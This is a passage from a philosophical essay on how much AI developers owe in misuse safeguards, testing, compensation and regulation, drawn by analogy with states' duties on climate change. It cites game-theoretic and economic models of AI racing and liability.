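In practice, models are rarely perfect substitutes, because they differ in price, ability and availability. Some would-be attackers also give up after the first refusal. The minimum can also rise later. If the three negligent developers adopt a good filter next year, the company that removed its safeguards becomes the weakest link. If every developer waits for the worst one to improve, none has a reason to strengthen its safeguards.

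It is harder to say how large a developer's share is, because AI risk has no counterpart to the carbon budget, which sets the size of the task for states. Under the minimum rule, a share is not even part of a total, since every sufficiently capable model needs the same level of protection. An attacker does not care whether a large company or a struggling start-up built the model. A principle such as ability to pay can therefore help decide who should pay for the start-up's safeguards, but it cannot justify weaker ones.

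One workable way to judge what a developer owes is to ask what precautions would keep the total risk acceptable if every developer of similar models took them. People will disagree about the answer, but it is a better guide than a company's own framework. A developer that promises less than it owes can keep its promise and still fall short, like a state that sets itself an easy climate pledge.

The best argument for making even one's own share conditional on what others do comes from game theory. Fudenberg and Koh show that when a safe pace is better for both firms than a race, each can hold the other to it by threatening to race forever after any breach. This threat has the same flaw as withholding emission cuts as a sanction, because carrying it out endangers people who had no part in the breach. It also works less well if firms can hide what they are building, since a cheating firm can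 then build a larger lead before its rival responds. In some of the cases Fudenberg and Koh study, firms keep to the safe pace only if new capabilities become public quickly enough.

Developers also have to judge their rivals' behaviour themselves, and they benefit from judging it harshly. A company cannot inspect a competitor's unreleased models the way anyone can look up a country's emissions. Suppose two careful developers each have a 10% chance every year of wrongly deciding that the other has defaulted. After five years, the chance that neither has made this mistake is about 35%. If each had promised to race in response, they would probably have started a race that neither wanted. It is safer if a developer does not threaten to stop doing its own share, and if an outside body decides whether a rival has defaulted before anyone responds.

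### Doing more than one's share

Schwenkenbecher's argument applies most directly where efforts add up. If a developer can find the security holes that three others should have looked for, and the burden is within its capacity, the people who depend on the software have much the same claim on that developer as the farmer whose harvest depends on extra emission cuts has on a state that can make them.

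For misuse safeguards, the argument fails if it means that the careful company must keep strengthening protection on its own models. Raising seven developers from 10 to 14.3 takes 30 units of effort and leaves the minimum at 0. But the reason behind Schwenkenbecher's duty still applies, because people still need protection. The careful company should therefore put its extra effort into tools that rivals will use, helping smaller companies install them, or defences that work whichever model the attacker chose. The closest climate parallel is paying for emission cuts in another country, except that a competitor offered help may suspect a trap.

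How much a company must do is even less clear than how much a state must do. A government can tax its citizens and borrow for decades, whereas a company that spends too much on other people's safety may lose its investors and be unable to help the next year. This suggests a lower ceiling on what a company must do. But the ceiling for a state protects people who might fall below a decent standard of living. Shareholders who earn less have a much weaker complaint, which suggests that a rich company could be required to give up a larger share of its profits than a state must give up of its budget. Both points seem right, and together they imply that a company may keep what it needs to continue useful safety work but can't refuse to help merely because its profits would fall.

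Firms have more reason for care when they cannot reverse a release, and Choi and colleagues' model helps show why. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the firm earns $1 billion in each of two years. If it is not, the firm pays $5 billion for each year that the system is in use. Releasing the system now earns $0.6 billion on average if the firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first year, but loses $0.4 billion on average if it cannot. Learning from a release is useful only if the firm can act on what it learns. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose weights thousands of people have already copied.

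Irreversibility also changes when a willing developer has to act. States get another chance every year to make up for missing emission cuts, but no extra effort can recall a dangerous model once a rival has published it. The willing developer therefore has to help with testing before the release.

The danger from AI is less certain than the danger from climate change. AI-assisted hacking easily meets two of Shue's tests for acting under uncertainty, because experts understand how the harm happens and can see the conditions for it developing. People disagree much more about how humans would lose control of AI, so the duty to spend heavily on preventing it is more open to dispute.

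### Unfairness and compensation

A careful developer has a stronger complaint about unfairness than most states do, because its rivals can profit directly from its caution. Suppose two months of testing would cost a company $100 million if every developer tested. If its rivals release their models during those months and take its customers, the testing might cost $500 million. The company would then pay five times as much to do only its own share.

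Murphy's cap, applied strictly, would let the company stop testing once it had lost $100 million, which could be long before it knew whether the model was safe. Murphy would probably not accept this, since he treats the duty not to harm separately. So the higher cost does not excuse the company from making its own product safe, though it weakens the case for demanding further work on other companies' risks.

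Karnein's reply to the complaint of unfairness still applies. The company's complaint is against its negligent rivals, and patients in a hospital that criminals attack should not have to suffer for it. Once it has done its own share, the company may stop when the burden becomes unreasonable, but not simply because a competitor gets away with doing less.

It is harder to work out what the negligent rivals owe the company. Under the sum rule, Finley's account applies easily, because the compliers did the defaulters' work and can charge them for it. Under the minimum rule, the seven careful developers did only their own work, but the other three made much of the 70 units of safety they produced useless. Wasted effort isn't quite the same as an extra burden, though complaining about it seems just as reasonable. The company would also have to prove that it lost customers because of its caution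 and not because its product was worse.

Compensating victims is more promising, because courts can hold companies liable in a way that they can rarely hold states liable. Choi and colleagues calculate how much a company should pay if the aim is to make it release a product at the right time. With only one firm in the market, the formula is:

liability = harm to society ÷ (1 + C)

Here C is the benefit to consumers divided by the firm's profit if the product turns out to be safe. If consumers gain as much as the firm, C is 1 and the firm should pay for half the harm. The reasoning is that a firm that receives only half the benefits of a safe product would be too cautious if it had to pay for all the harm of an unsafe one.

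Finley would presumably want the victims to receive everything they lost, so the two approaches conflict. A government could avoid the conflict by charging the firm half of the losses and paying the victims the rest from taxes, but then taxpayers would bear part of the cost of the firm's mistake. When Choi and colleagues add a competitor, the advantage of being first can lead both firms to release too early even under the right liability. No liability rule would work after a catastrophe that destroyed the company or the courts.

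### Changing the incentives

Caney's sixth response, changing the incentives, is more promising for AI developers than for states because developers, unlike states, have governments above them that can pass binding rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

By Gan's figures, one laboratory nearly stopping lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points, and a binding common rule lowers it by 69. If a developer had to choose between stopping and campaigning for the rule, campaigning would do more good only if it raised the chance of getting the rule by at least about 27 percentage points. Hardly any company could be confident of that. But stopping could put the company out of business, whereas it can campaign and do its own share at the same time.

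The rule would also have to limit the speed of development. Gan argues that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it requires audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, if the audits led every laboratory to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on speed would lower it to 4%. The model omits foreign rivals' access to published research and applies the limit to every laboratory, so a limit in one country would probably achieve less.

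Seven companies that agree to slow their research could be breaking competition law, an obstacle that seven willing states do not face when they sign a pact to cut more emissions. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise the same concern. A government can solve this by setting the pace of research itself or by exempting genuine safety agreements from the law.

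Governments could also support the careful developers. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the effect depends partly on how the developers' risks combine. Subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often make things worse. A government would therefore need to know how much more careful each applicant is than its rivals, and every applicant would have a reason to exaggerate this.

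### Whether building frontier AI is itself the harm

Everything so far assumes that a careful developer does its share by building AI safely. Shue's argument that a state must stop its own harmful emissions could support the stricter conclusion that a developer must stop building the most capable systems. A critic of the AI companies can say that building these systems endangers people everywhere, that those people have no say in it, and that a company can always do something else. On that view, a careful developer is like a state that burns gas while its neighbours burn coal, because it does less damage than the others but still endangers people.

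In one respect the argument is stronger against companies than against states. A state that gives up fossil fuels still has to keep its people warm, but nobody depends on any particular company building the next AI model. In Gan's model, a laboratory that leaves the race could also reduce the risk even if the others carry on. The chance of a catastrophe is 81% with four laboratories, 75% with three and 53% with two, because each laboratory races less hard when it has fewer rivals.

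Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms may go on racing even when the expected value of success has become negative. As Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris article, a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well race and hope to win. Shue rejects the same excuse from states that say others will warm the planet anyway.

Developers can reply that high emissions are already harming people, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. That is a real difference, but most people would not let a factory expose a town to a serious risk of explosion just because it had not exploded yet. Developers can also reply that AI could save many lives, for example by speeding up medical research, so stopping it could harm vital interests too. This weakens Shue's requirement that a harmless alternative exist, but it does not fully answer him, because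 fossil fuels also saved lives and the question is whether people can have the benefits more safely.

The most important reply is that a careful company reduces the total risk by taking part. It may invent safeguards that others copy or show governments what is possible, and if it left, less careful companies might lead. Gan's figures cannot settle this, because all the laboratories in that model are equally careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant could help in some circumstances. But that entrant would put safety ahead of speed, so the finding offers little support to a private company trying to stay ahead.

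Shue objects only to *excessive* emissions, and a developer might similarly argue that some AI research is safe enough to continue. That seems plausible for many systems, but for the most capable ones the developer has to show that its own work keeps the risk acceptable. A developer that instead claims to reduce the total risk has to show that the world is safer with it than without it, not just that it is safer than its rivals. At present, developers mostly judge these claims themselves, and each would lose its business if it found them false.
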